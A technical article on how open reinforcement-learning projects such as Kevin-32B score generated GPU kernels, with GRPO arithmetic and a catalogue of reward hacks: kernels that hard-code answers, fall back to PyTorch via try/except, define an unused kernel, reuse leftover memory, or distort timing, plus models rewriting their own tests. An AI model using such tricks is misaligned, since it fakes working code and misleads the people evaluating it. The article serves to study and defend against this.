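# Reward formulas in open GPU-kernel reinforcement-learning projects and the exploits each invited

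## How a generated GPU kernel is scored and how the score trains the model

A GPU kernel is a program that runs on a graphics processing unit, a chip built to do many small calculations at once. Each step of a neural network, such as multiplying two matrices, runs as one or more kernels, so the network's speed and running cost depend largely on how well they are written. Writing good kernels takes rare expertise, and since 2025 several research groups have tried to train language models to do it using reinforcement learning. The model writes a program, testing software gives the program a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring programs become more likely. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (Yu, Zang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field, including Kevin, CUDA-L1 and CUDA Agent, which write code in CUDA, and AutoTriton,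 TritonRL and Dr. Kernel, which write it in Triton.

These projects train models to write fast, correct GPU kernels, but they can only reward measurements of speed and correctness. A kernel can score well on those measurements in ways the designers did not intend, without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. How much of it occurs depends on the project's reward formula and its harness, the software that compiles, runs, checks and times each generated kernel.

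### What the model has to write

CUDA is NVIDIA's platform, an extension of C and C++ in which the programmer controls individual threads, the several kinds of memory on the chip, and when threads wait for one another (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). Triton looks like Python and spares the programmer most of that detail. In the tasks below, the generated kernel usually sits inside a Python file that can also use PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks. PyTorch contains expert-written kernels for nearly every common operation, so a file that only calls PyTorch will run well.

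The standard set of tasks is KernelBench, which Ouyang, Guo and colleagues released in February 2025. Each of its 250 tasks supplies a reference implementation, a PyTorch class named Model that performs some neural-network computation. The language model must return a class named ModelNew that does the same work faster. The task also fixes the size of the inputs, so only their values vary from test to test. One sample task multiplies a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix. The sample answer is a real but naive kernel that starts one thread for each of the 65,536 cells of the result, and each thread loops over the 131,072 products it has to add up.

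Level 1 holds 100 single operations. Level 2 holds 100 short sequences of operations, where a good kernel can save time by fusing several operations into one. Level 3 holds 50 complete network architectures. The original prompt lets the model replace some operations and leave the others to PyTorch, as a human engineer would, but it does not specify how much the model must replace to complete the task.

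Speedup means the runtime of the reference divided by the runtime of the kernel: 2 is twice as fast, 0.5 is half as fast. KernelBench's own metric counts the share of the $N$ tasks on which the kernel is correct and its speedup exceeds a threshold $p$:

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(\text{correct}_i \land \text{speedup}_i > p\right)$$

fast₀ is the share of kernels that are correct, and fast₁ is the share that are correct and faster than PyTorch. When the benchmark came out, the best models averaged below 20% on fast₁. The metric is fairly robust to inflated speedups, since a fake 100x speedup adds no more to fast₁ than a real 1.1x speedup. An average of speedups lacks this protection, as does a reward that grows with speed. Ouyang and colleagues also suggested using thresholds below 1 for training, because reaching even a fraction of PyTorch's speed has some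 value. Several later formulas apply this idea and reward slow but correct kernels.

### The scoring sequence

A harness usually checks the format first, looking for a code block, the class name, and perhaps the words that mark a kernel definition. This establishes that there is something to compile. Because the check only covers the text, a program that defines a kernel but never uses it can still pass.

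Compilation comes next, and then a trial run. Compiling catches syntax errors and mismatched types, and running catches crashes, illegal memory accesses and hangs. A function that just returns a block of zeros passes both. According to *InCoder-32B* (2026), TritonBench, a benchmark for Triton code, scores running without error separately from matching the reference. Ouyang and colleagues found that reasoning models produced fewer crashes than other models, but that all the models had about equal trouble computing correct results.

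The correctness test feeds random inputs to the reference and the kernel and compares their outputs. KernelBench does this five times. Ouyang and colleagues point out that no such test can prove two programs equivalent, because program equivalence is undecidable in general. They defend the choice of five trials with an experiment that ran 100 generated kernels through 100 trials each. Fifty kernels passed every trial, and the 19 that gave wrong values failed every trial, so running more than five would not have changed any result. This is decent evidence that five trials catch accidental mistakes, but much weaker evidence that they catch errors in code that training has selected for passing the test.

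An example from 2026 shows the difference. ReLU is an operation that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.5 writing a ReLU kernel that recognised the test's input size and handed the input back untouched. Their standard test drew every value from between 0 and 1, so the output was right every time, and the reported speedup was 374. A single negative input would have exposed it. (The sample matrix task in the 2025 paper draws from a normal distribution, about half of which is negative.)

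The comparison also needs a tolerance, since two correct kernels can round differently. KernelBench allowed a difference of 10⁻², which *The FM Agent* (2025) tightened to 10⁻⁴ for its own experiments. The looser tolerance works when outputs are around 1, but when they are around 0.001, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. *KernelBench v0.1*, a Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab post that accompanied a revision of the benchmark, reports that the evaluation organisation METR filtered out 43 of the original tasks for this and related faults, such as outputs that barely changed between random seeds.

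Timing is the last step. KernelBench runs each program 3 times to warm up, then takes the mean time of 100 more runs. The spread across trials stays under 3%, so the measurement is repeatable, but it can still measure the wrong thing. On NVIDIA's H100, the original ReLU task took 0.013 milliseconds, so short that the fixed time needed to launch any kernel could far exceed the time spent on the calculation. The revised version takes about 7 milliseconds.

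The reference can also be slow for reasons unrelated to the kernel. Zhang and colleagues added hidden correctness tests and switched on TF32 in PyTorch, a faster and slightly less precise mode for matrix multiplication that one line of code enables. With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88. In their breakdown for Levels 1 and 2, the faster baseline accounts for more of the fall than the hidden tests do, so a good part of the apparent gain came from a slow baseline rather than from cheating.

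One simple defence against absurd timings is to calculate the minimum time a task could take. The Stanford lab estimates from the chip's specifications that an H100 needs at least 0.138 milliseconds to multiply two 4096 by 4096 matrices in 16-bit precision, so a kernel with a shorter reported time has not done the multiplication. This check does not catch a fake kernel with a plausible reported time.

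None of these steps tests whether a custom kernel performed the computation. That requires a separate validity check, which KernelBench's original sequence did not include.

### From measurements to a reward

One general formula covers the terms that projects have combined:

$$R = V\left(a_F F + a_B B + a_X X + a_C C + C\,g(s)\right)$$

$F$, $B$, $X$ and $C$ are each 1 or 0, and indicate whether the answer has the right format, builds, executes without error and gives correct output. The weights $a_F$, $a_B$ and $a_X$ are partial credit for intermediate results. The weight $a_C$ is the correctness bonus, a fixed reward for any kernel that passes the output comparison, however slow. $V$ is the validity check, and a project without one effectively sets $V = 1$ for every answer. The function $g(s)$ turns the speedup $s$ into reward, and it is multiplied by $C$ so that wrong answers earn nothing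 for being fast.

Most of the argument is about $V$ and $g$. Here is what some simple choices of $g$ pay to an honest kernel slightly slower than PyTorch, to a good honest kernel, and to the fake ReLU:

| Choice of $g(s)$ | $s = 0.9$ | $s = 1.5$ | $s = 374$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed ignored | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raw speedup, $s$ | 0.9 | 1.5 | 374 |
| Clipped speedup, with a maximum of 2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2 |
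| Natural logarithm of $s$ | −0.11 | 0.41 | 5.92 |
| Step: 1 if $s > 1$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Kevin's May 2025 reward formula added the raw speedup to a correctness bonus. Whether clipping the speedup helps depends on how the training algorithm uses the reward.

### GRPO and the answer that wins alone

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, came out of the DeepSeekMath project, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts. For each task the model writes a group of $G$ answers. The harness scores them, and the algorithm compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

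$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$A_i$ is the advantage. The update makes the text of that answer more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference model.

Now take a hard task on which one answer earns a reward $r$ and the other $G - 1$ earn 0. The mean is $r/G$. The variance is

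$$\frac{1}{G}\left[\left(r - \frac{r}{G}\right)^2 + (G-1)\left(\frac{r}{G}\right)^2\right] = \frac{r^2(G-1)}{G^2}$$

and the standard deviation is therefore $r\sqrt{G-1}/G$. Dividing the winner's lead over the mean by this gives

$$A = \frac{r(G-1)/G}{r\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}$$

The reward $r$ cancels out, so with 16 answers in the group the winner's advantage is 3.87 whether it earned 374, 2 or 0.01. Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G - 1$, gets 3.75, and $r$ still cancels. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes that many implementations add a small constant to the denominator. This constant matters only when the reward is also tiny.

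If the only successful answer is an exploit, clipping its reward has no effect as long as it still earns more than the 15 failures. Under the same condition, giving the failures equal partial credit has no effect either, because adding a constant to every reward shifts the mean by the same amount. The designer has to lower the exploit's reward to what the failures earn, or get other answers to succeed.

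Weaker models probably produce groups with only one rewarded kernel fairly often. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which most answers to a hard question score 0 and the group offers little guidance. On KernelBench, the language model DeepSeek-V3 produced no correct kernel in 100 attempts at each of 34 convolution tasks. When a model fails this often, any trick that passes the output test will be the only answer in the group with a reward. Stronger models fail less often. GPT-5.5, given five tries, solved 99% of Level 1 under the stricter tests of Zhang and colleagues.

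Once an honest kernel turns up in the same group, the size of the exploit's reward starts to matter. Suppose one honest kernel earns 1.2, one exploit earns the amount in the left column, and the other 14 answers earn 0:

| Exploit's reward | Exploit's advantage | Honest kernel's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.87 | −0.21 |
| 2 | 3.29 | 1.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 3.75 |
| 0 | −0.26 | 3.87 |

The top row shows the worst case, in which an exploit with a reward of 100 raises the group's mean so much that the algorithm trains the model away from the honest kernel. Capping the reward at 2 fixes this, though the algorithm still reinforces the exploit more strongly than the honest kernel. Even at a reward of 0.3, a quarter of the honest kernel's, the exploit's advantage is positive. It turns negative only below 0.08, where the reward falls below the group's mean.

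If $k$ of the $G$ answers in a group earn the same reward and the rest earn 0, each rewarded answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$. In a group of 16, that is 3.87 when one answer succeeds, 1 when eight do, and 0 when all 16 do. Training therefore reinforces a new exploit most strongly per answer when it is rarest. Once every answer in a group uses the exploit, the advantages are all 0, so that group does nothing to train the model out of it.

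All this depends on dividing by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions a 2025 proposal to drop that division, though this would give less weight to questions with only a few correct answers. The lone winner's signal would then be $r(G-1)/G$, so clipping its reward from 100 to 2 would reduce the signal from about 94 to about 1.9.

### Early warnings about weak harnesses

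Projects that started in the spring of 2025 had a recent warning about exploits. In February, the Japanese startup Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write kernels and an evolutionary search to improve the fastest ones. Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. The system did not use reinforcement learning, but it had a harness and selected strongly for speed. Outsiders could not reproduce the results. According to Import AI's *Cheating reasoning models; better CUDA kernels via AI; life models* (2025), one of them examined the published kernels and found that the system had bypassed the correctness check.

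By 24 February Sakana had apologised. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025), the company blamed a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" and conceded that the system could find other exploits in the tasks themselves. Sakana had already thrown out some early results because the system was reusing output left over from a PyTorch run, but it missed the similar exploit in the evaluation code.

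In September, Sakana's researchers tested a new system on KernelBench's first two levels. Lange and colleagues report an average speedup of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks they judged compromised. One of those tasks applies softmax, which scales a set of numbers so that they sum to 1, to a single number. The answer is always 1, and a kernel with that answer hard-coded achieved a speedup of 124. Another task multiplies by a diagonal matrix, which a kernel can do by scaling rows and skipping the zeros. Lange and colleagues count the resulting speedup of 51 as contamination because the reference implementation is needlessly slow. Ouyang and colleagues had found the same shortcut in February, with a speedup of 13, and presented it as an interesting algorithmic optimisation. Both readings are defensible, but a reward formula takes into account only the measured speedup.

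The KernelBench v0.1 post, which came out later that year, lists four hacks that the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab had seen repeatedly. In one, the program skips the kernel and calls PyTorch or an NVIDIA library. In another, the program contains a real kernel but never calls it, and PyTorch or some simpler code does the work, so the program also passes a format check that looks for kernel code. Only a validity check can stop these two hacks, because their output is correct and receives the full correctness bonus. The speedup term adds roughly 1 when PyTorch does the work.

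A third kind of program computes nothing and returns memory that still holds the reference's answer. It also earns the correctness bonus and an enormous speedup. The remaining hack does the computation but distorts the timing, for instance by running the work on a different CUDA stream (a separate queue of GPU work) from the one the harness is timing, as happened in CUDA-L1. The output may be correct in this case, and all of the false reward comes through $g(s)$.

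## May 2025: Kevin rewards correctness plus raw speedup

In May 2025 Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, and researchers at Stanford University announced Kevin-32B (short for "Kernel Devin"), a language model that writes CUDA kernels. They built it by training QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, with GRPO on 180 KernelBench tasks, 90 from each of the first two levels. Anyone can download the weights from Cognition's *Kevin-32B* page on Hugging Face.

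Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin-32B*, describe the usual scoring sequence of format check, compilation, correctness test and timing. The score is

$$S = 0.3\,C + C\,s$$

with $C$ and $s$ as in the general formula above. The correctness bonus $a_C$ is 0.3, $g(s)$ is the raw speedup, and there is no partial credit.

A correct kernel at half PyTorch's speed earns 0.8, and one at twice PyTorch's speed earns 2.3. The 0.3 correctness bonus makes up three quarters of the score at a speedup of 0.1, but only about 3% at a speedup of 10. The score has no upper limit, so the fake ReLU kernel from 2026 would have earned 374.3. A program that just calls PyTorch would earn about 1.3 if the harness accepted it, which became a problem in Kevin's early runs.

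On very short tasks, launch time also masks the speed differences that this reward is meant to capture. If launching takes 10 microseconds and two kernels compute for 1 and 3 microseconds, the harness measures 11 and 13, so a threefold difference in speed shrinks to a ratio of 1.18. The Kevin team therefore enlarged the inputs of the affected tasks before training. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab aimed for 1 to 15 milliseconds per task in its later revision.

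### Choosing the correctness bonus

The team set the correctness bonus at 0.3 after small single-turn training runs on QwQ-32B, in which the model writes one kernel per attempt and cannot revise it. With a bonus of 1.0, the reward levelled off and then fell. According to the team, the model concentrated on producing correct kernels and explored faster ones less. With no bonus, the reward also levelled off. The team concluded that correctness needs its own reward, but not too large a one.

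The GRPO arithmetic makes the first result plausible. Take a group of 16 answers in which eight kernels are wrong, seven are correct with a speedup of 0.5, and one is correct with a speedup of 1.5. Their advantages depend on the bonus as follows:

| Correctness bonus | Wrong kernel | Correct, speedup 0.5 | Correct, speedup 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | 0.48 | 3.04 |
| 0.3 | −0.89 | 0.65 | 2.58 |
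| 1.0 | −0.96 | 0.81 | 2.00 |

With no bonus, the fast kernel's advantage is more than six times that of a slow one and nearly equal to that of all seven slow kernels combined. With a bonus of 1.0, it is only about two and a half times that of a slow one, and the slow kernels' combined advantage is almost three times the fast kernel's. The bonus has this effect only when some answers are wrong, because if all 16 are correct, they all receive it and only speed separates them.

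A bonus of 0 has a different drawback, which is that training may not reinforce a correct kernel if it is slow. Suppose 14 kernels are wrong, one is correct with a speedup of 1.5, and one is correct but runs at a tenth of PyTorch's speed. Without a bonus, the group's mean reward is exactly 0.1, the same as the slow kernel's reward, so that kernel's advantage is 0. A bonus of 0.3 raises its advantage to 0.60.

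There are decent theoretical reasons for a moderate bonus, but the experimental support for 0.3 in particular is thin. The published evidence consists of training-reward curves for the two rejected weights, and those curves use different scales because the plotted reward includes the bonus. A better comparison would give the speed and correctness of each resulting model on the same test tasks. Baronio and colleagues also say that their main single-turn run, which used the chosen formula, began to plateau after 25 steps, so a plateau is not much of an argument against the other two weights.

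Training was also generally unstable. In several runs, the model began producing repetitive or nonsensical text around steps 35 to 40, which might explain some of the declines in reward. Full runs took several days on the available hardware, and the team acknowledges that it could not run more exhaustive comparisons. It's reasonable to conclude that 0.3 worked, but not that 0.1 or 0.5 would have done worse.

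### Partial credit and the length penalty

Kevin gives no reward for code that compiles and runs but computes the wrong result. In runs on smaller models, Baronio and colleagues had tried giving partial credit for successful parsing, compilation and execution, but they dropped it because they found that it could distract the model from the objective of correct and fast kernels. They don't publish figures for this, so the size of the effect is unclear.

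Giving credit for compiling alone would probably cause problems under GRPO. Suppose that, on a hard task, 15 answers fail to compile and one compiles but gives wrong output. Under Kevin's score, all 16 get 0, so the group has no effect on the model. If compiling earned any credit, however small, the one program that compiles would get an advantage of 3.87, the same as a lone correct kernel. Training would then push the model towards code that compiles, and the simplest such code may have little to do with the task.

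The problem shrinks once correct kernels appear. Suppose one kernel is correct and earns 0.9 in total, seven only compile and earn 0.1 each, and eight earn nothing. The mean is 0.1, so the seven have an advantage of 0 and the algorithm reinforces only the correct kernel. Partial credit therefore has most of its influence on tasks that the model can't yet solve. This is also the best argument for it, because the model would otherwise learn nothing from those tasks. The Kevin team partly avoided the dilemma by moving to a stronger base model, and several projects in 2026 went back to partial credit.

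The team also tested a length penalty on a 14-billion-parameter model. The penalty, proposed by the developers of the Kimi models, lowers the reward for long responses to encourage shorter reasoning. Within 10 training steps, the model had stopped writing any reasoning before its code, and the training reward collapsed. Leaving out the reasoning is the easiest way to shorten a response, and doing so loses little reward at first if most of the model's kernels are failing anyway.

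Later data from Kevin shows why a length penalty might have seemed sensible. *ConCuR* (Kong, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used Kevin to write five kernels for each of 18,162 PyTorch programs. For a given task, the kernels that followed shorter reasoning were more often correct. Long reasoning often contained self-doubt and repeated checks of results that were already right. Reasoning length had almost no correlation with speedup (−0.047).

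But forcing reasoning to be short won't necessarily make the code correct, even though the two are correlated. Kong and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they selected examples for training a new model by imitation. Training on only the correct kernels with the shortest reasoning gave 35% correct on Level 1 in a single attempt, compared with 58% when the selection also considered speed and the balance of task types.

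### Dividing the reward among several turns

Kevin's training gives the model several attempts to improve its kernel, unlike the single-turn setup in the previous section. After each turn, the harness returns an error message if the code failed or the measured speedup if it was correct, and the model then writes a new version. In training, each task had 16 separate trajectories of four turns, which gives 64 kernels to score.

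Baronio and colleagues first treated a whole trajectory as one training example and scored it by its best kernel. After a few turns, the accumulated reasoning could reach 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, too much to train on, so they deleted the reasoning from earlier turns and kept only the code, the test results and a short summary the model wrote of its own thinking. The single reward also didn't show which turn had helped, so they made each turn a separate training example with its own reward.

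That reward can't just be the turn's own score, because a slow or broken kernel may be a necessary step towards a fast one. The team compared two ways of including later scores. If $S_i$ is the score at turn $i$, $T$ is the last turn and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the reward for turn $t$ is either

$$R_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t}S_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad R_t^{\text{max}} = \max_{i \ge t}\ \gamma^{\,i-t}S_i$$

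The sum adds the current score and all later ones, with each score discounted more the later it comes. The maximum takes only the largest discounted score. Kevin's final training run used the sum with $\gamma = 0.4$, so a score counts for 40% of its value one turn later, 16% two turns later, and 6.4% three turns later.

The May announcement includes a worked case on LayerNorm, an operation that rescales numbers to a standard mean and spread. The first kernel was correct but slow, with a speedup of 0.6. The model saw this figure, looked for a better way to divide the work among threads, and reached 4.27. Its third attempt gave wrong output, and the fourth failed because the reasoning ran too long. Over these four turns, the two formulas give:

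| Turn | Speedup | Score $S$ | Reward by sum | Reward by maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.73 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 4.27 | 4.57 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| 3 | failed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | failed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using the sum, the first turn's reward is 0.9 + 0.4 × 4.57 = 2.73. Using the maximum, it is the larger of 0.9 and 1.83, so the first kernel's quality has no effect here. If that kernel had crashed and the second turn had still gone as well, the first turn's reward would still be 1.83 under the maximum but would drop by 0.9 under the sum.

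On a fifth turn, the model corrected its mistake from the third and reached a speedup of 9.61. Four-turn training would have missed this result, the best in the trajectory, and given the two failed turns no reward. With a fifth turn included, the fourth turn would earn 3.96 and the third 1.59 under either formula. Failed code therefore gets a kind of partial credit, but only if it leads to a correct kernel, which credit for compiling does not require.

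Baronio and colleagues expected the maximum to work better, since a user only needs the single fastest kernel, but the sum with a factor of 0.4 came out ahead in a comparison that also included a factor of 0.8. They don't establish why. Judging from the LayerNorm figures, one possible reason is that the sum keeps information about each turn's own kernel. A factor of 0.8 may be a problem because it would give the first turn a summed reward of 4.56, practically the same as the second turn's, even though the second turn made the actual improvement.

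However, the sum also rewards repetition. If a model writes a kernel that scores 1.3 on the first turn and resubmits it three times, that first turn earns 2.11, compared with 1.3 under the maximum. Whether this is bad depends on the goal, since the sum also rewards a model for staying correct when it tries something new.

With raw speedup, either formula can also pass a false score back to earlier turns. If a kernel with a fake speedup of 374 appears on the fourth turn, its discounted value at the first turn is 24. A first attempt with no exploit, even one that failed to compile, would then receive a far higher reward in that trajectory than an equally good attempt elsewhere.

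Like Kevin, *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which trains models to write kernels for AMD chips, uses discounting, with three turns and a factor of 0.6. It calculates that the first turn's own score carries about 51% of the weight in that turn's reward. For Kevin's four turns, the figure is 62%, so Kevin's training puts somewhat more emphasis on the kernel the model has just written.

### Results on unseen tasks

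The May announcement mostly reported results on the entire dataset, including the 180 training tasks, because the 20 tasks held back for testing were too few to give stable figures. Kevin solved 89% of the tasks in the entire dataset, with a mean speedup of 1.41. For a fairer test, the team then built 80 new tasks in the style of Level 2. Each combines one computationally intensive operation, such as a convolution, with two to five others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the PyTorch programs, and the researchers inspected them by hand. With the 20 held-back tasks, this made 100 tasks that Kevin had not been trained on.

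On the new set, *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella et al., 2026) reports that training raised correctness from 56% to 82% and mean speedup from 0.53 to 1.10. OpenAI's o4-mini reached a mean speedup of 0.78. These figures come from the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version and are unchanged from summer 2025.

Each figure is based on 128 kernels per task, from 16 trajectories of eight turns. A task counts as solved if any of its kernels was correct, and its speedup is that of the fastest correct one. The mean speedup of 1.10 is therefore what a user would get by generating 128 kernels per task and keeping the best, so it doesn't show that a typical Kevin kernel beats PyTorch.

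Failed kernels get a performance score of 0, so solving more tasks raises the mean speedup even if the kernels get no faster. Dividing the mean by the share of tasks solved roughly corrects for this. The base model's best kernels then average about 0.95 on the tasks it solved, and Kevin's average about 1.34. If the base model had solved 82% of tasks with the same 0.95 average, its overall mean would have been around 0.78. By this estimate, a bit under half of the improvement came from solving more tasks and the rest from faster kernels, though the newly solved tasks may offer more or less room for speedup than the old ones.

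To find out what the multi-turn reward contributed, the team also trained QwQ-32B on single turns and gave all the models the same budget of 128 kernels per task. The budget could go into many separate attempts or into fewer attempts with more revision. Each cell gives correctness, then mean speedup:

| Model | 128 trajectories, 1 turn | 32 trajectories, 4 turns | 16 trajectories, 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
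| QwQ-32B, no further training | 54%, 0.42 | 52%, 0.47 | 57%, 0.53 |
| Single-turn training | 73%, 0.70 | 79%, 0.81 | 82%, 0.85 |
| Multi-turn training (Kevin) | 76%, 0.65 | 83%, 1.02 | 82%, 1.10 |

With eight turns, both trained models solve 82% of the tasks, so single-turn training is enough to achieve the full gain in correctness. The multi-turn reward improves mean speedup from 0.85 to 1.10. When neither model may revise its work, the single-turn model produces slightly faster kernels, which is consistent with multi-turn training teaching the model to use feedback. Revision helps even the untrained model, raising its mean speedup from 0.42 to 0.53.

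The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward formula, because multi-turn training also gives the model practice at reading feedback and four kernels per trajectory to learn from instead of one. The separate test of summing rewards against taking their maximum is better evidence about the formula, but the May announcement reports that test's results on a dataset made up mostly of training tasks.

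The mean speedup also depends heavily on a few very fast kernels, and so does Kevin's reward. In the May experiments, Baronio and colleagues tried a more elaborate search that repeatedly kept the four best trajectories and copied them, which raised the mean speedup on the entire dataset to 1.56. When they varied the settings of this search, those with a higher median speedup had a lower mean.

### Tests by other researchers

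Kong and colleagues, who are not part of the Kevin team, tested Kevin and QwQ-32B on the original Levels 1 and 2. With one attempt per task, correctness rose from 18% with QwQ-32B to 50% with Kevin on Level 1, and from 17% to 46% on Level 2. The share of kernels that were both correct and faster than PyTorch rose from 7% to 16% on Level 1 and from 11% to 27% on Level 2. These are large improvements, but Kong and colleagues point out that Kevin had trained on 180 of these 200 tasks, so the results don't show how much comes from general skill and how much from familiarity with the tasks.

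Even with that familiarity, Kevin did much better on correctness than on speed. Kong and colleagues sorted the 200 tasks by how much reasoning they required and gave each model ten tries. Kevin solved every easy task, 91% of the medium ones and 67% of the hard ones, with geometric mean speedups of 1.22, 0.75 and 0.38. DeepSeek-V3.1-Think, a much larger model with no special training for kernels, had nearly identical speedups of 1.22, 0.75 and 0.40 but solved fewer tasks in all three groups. Kevin's advantage on this test was therefore in correctness, even though the speedup term provided most of Kevin's reward for a typical correct kernel.

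Direct comparisons on Kevin's own test set have been harder. *CudaForge* (2025), whose system writes kernels without additional training, reports 98% correctness and a mean speedup of 1.66 on KernelBench's first two levels, compared with 82% and 1.10 for Kevin. But the tasks are different, and *CudaForge* says a fully fair comparison is impossible because Kevin's prompts, evaluation setup and benchmark details are not public. This somewhat overstates what is missing, since the May announcement includes an example prompt and the weights are available. Still, we can't tell from these speedups which approach produces faster kernels.

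## May to July 2025: Kevin gives zero reward to copied PyTorch code

Under Kevin's formula, a copy of the reference implementation would score 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3, while a genuine kernel running at 0.6 times PyTorch's speed would score 0.9. A copy would therefore outscore every genuine kernel slower than PyTorch.

Most kernels that didn't copy PyTorch code were slower than PyTorch or wrong. When Baronio and colleagues tested the untrained QwQ-32B on their 100 unseen tasks, 11% of its eight-turn trajectories contained a correct kernel, and the best speedup per trajectory averaged 0.08, counting failures as 0. The average best score was therefore about 0.3 × 0.11 + 0.08 = 0.11. After training, Kevin's figures were 46% and 0.40, which gives 0.54, still less than half of what a single copy would have earned.

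### Three programs that leave the work to PyTorch

The team's early experiments used smaller models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. Baronio and colleagues report three hacks from these runs, and their July 2025 paper adds code excerpts and the rule that gave each hack zero reward.

The simplest hack was to copy PyTorch code. The published excerpt, from a ReLU task, creates PyTorch's own ReLU layer and returns its result. The team responded by giving zero reward to any program that contains "torch.nn" or "torch.nn.functional", the parts of PyTorch that hold its ready-made layers and functions.

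Another hack used Python's error handling. Python runs the code in a "try" block and switches to the "except" block if an error occurs. The model put its CUDA kernel in the first block and PyTorch in the second, so PyTorch computed the result whenever the kernel failed to compile. A broken kernel therefore earned a higher reward than a working one that was slower than PyTorch. With a working kernel at 0.6 times PyTorch's speed, the program earns 0.9, but a typo that stops the kernel from compiling raises the score to about 1.3. The hack doesn't help if the kernel runs but returns wrong numbers, because that doesn't trigger an error. Kevin's training gave zero reward to any program that contained "try" or "except".

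The model also wrote classes that inherit from the reference class. Such a class has all the reference's methods without repeating its code, so its body can be just "pass", Python's instruction to do nothing. The published excerpt defines the class twice, first with a CUDA implementation and then as an empty subclass of the reference. Python keeps the later definition, so the program contains a kernel but never runs it. The team gave zero reward to programs that contain "pass".

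In the general formula, these rules are a validity check $V$ that only examines the program's text. The May announcement also mentions zero reward for answers without a CUDA kernel, but the answer that defines the class twice would meet that requirement. The same trick would also work against AutoTriton's rule, which checks for the decorator that marks a Triton kernel.

### Does hacking come from tasks that are too hard?

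Baronio and colleagues think models hack when tasks are far too hard for them. If the model fails almost every time, a hacked kernel is "the only action with a positive advantage", and training reinforces it heavily. This is consistent with how GRPO calculates advantages, since a lone rewarded answer among 16 has an advantage of 3.87 whatever its reward. In Kevin's multi-turn runs, the team normalised rewards across all 64 kernels for a task, so a lone success on the first turn would have an advantage of 7.94.

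But the arithmetic also shows that failure isn't the only condition that favours copying. Here are the advantages for some groups of 16 answers under Kevin's formula without the text rules, if every honest correct kernel has a speedup of 0.6:

| Answers in the group | Copy | Honest kernel | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 copy, 15 failures | 3.87 | – | −0.26 |
| 1 copy, 1 honest kernel, 14 failures | 3.14 | 2.06 | −0.37 |
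| 1 copy, 8 honest kernels, 7 failures | 1.61 | 0.77 | −1.11 |
| 1 copy, 15 honest kernels | 3.87 | −0.26 | – |
| 12 copies, 1 honest kernel, 3 failures | 0.53 | −0.26 | −2.04 |

In the fourth group, the model solves the task honestly 15 times out of 16, and training still pushes it towards the copy. If those 15 kernels had a speedup of 1.5, the copy's advantage would be −3.87. So to remove the incentive to copy, the model's kernels have to match PyTorch's speed, which is much harder than being correct. Only 15% of the finished Kevin's trajectories on unseen tasks contained a correct kernel at least as fast as PyTorch, so Kevin was probably not good enough to make the rules unnecessary. The last group shows how copying can reinforce itself, because a slow honest kernel earns less than the mean reward once 11 of the other 15 answers are copies.

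The Kevin team doesn't publish how often any model hacked, and it changed both the rules and the base model, so outsiders can't tell how much each change helped.

Wu and Tang (2026) ran a more controlled test in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They used GRPO to train two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode programming problems, and let the models overwrite the function that tested their solutions. When trained on medium and hard problems, both models learned to rewrite the tests. When trained on easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving the problems legitimately, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still learned to rewrite the tests. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct answers could contribute to each training update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models began hacking successfully.

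This gives decent support to the idea that models hack because honest solutions rarely earn reward. The result is more striking because a hack in this experiment earned no more than a correct solution, while in Kevin's setup a copied PyTorch program earns more than a slow kernel. However, the experiment used models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with an unusually easy exploit, and they weren't writing GPU code.

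Difficulty seems to matter outside training too. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted a solution file and an exploitable bug in the games Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and 15-Puzzle, then tested five existing models at five levels of difficulty. Most of the models hacked more often as the games got harder. The models weren't being trained during these tests, so advantage normalisation at that stage can't be the reason. A model that already takes shortcuts on hard tasks will produce more hacks for GRPO to reinforce.

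The problem still occurs with more capable models. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six types of hack that appeared during training of a far stronger model than QwQ-32B. One was a program that just calls the baseline operator, much like the copies from the 7-billion-parameter model.

### Why the team also changed the base model

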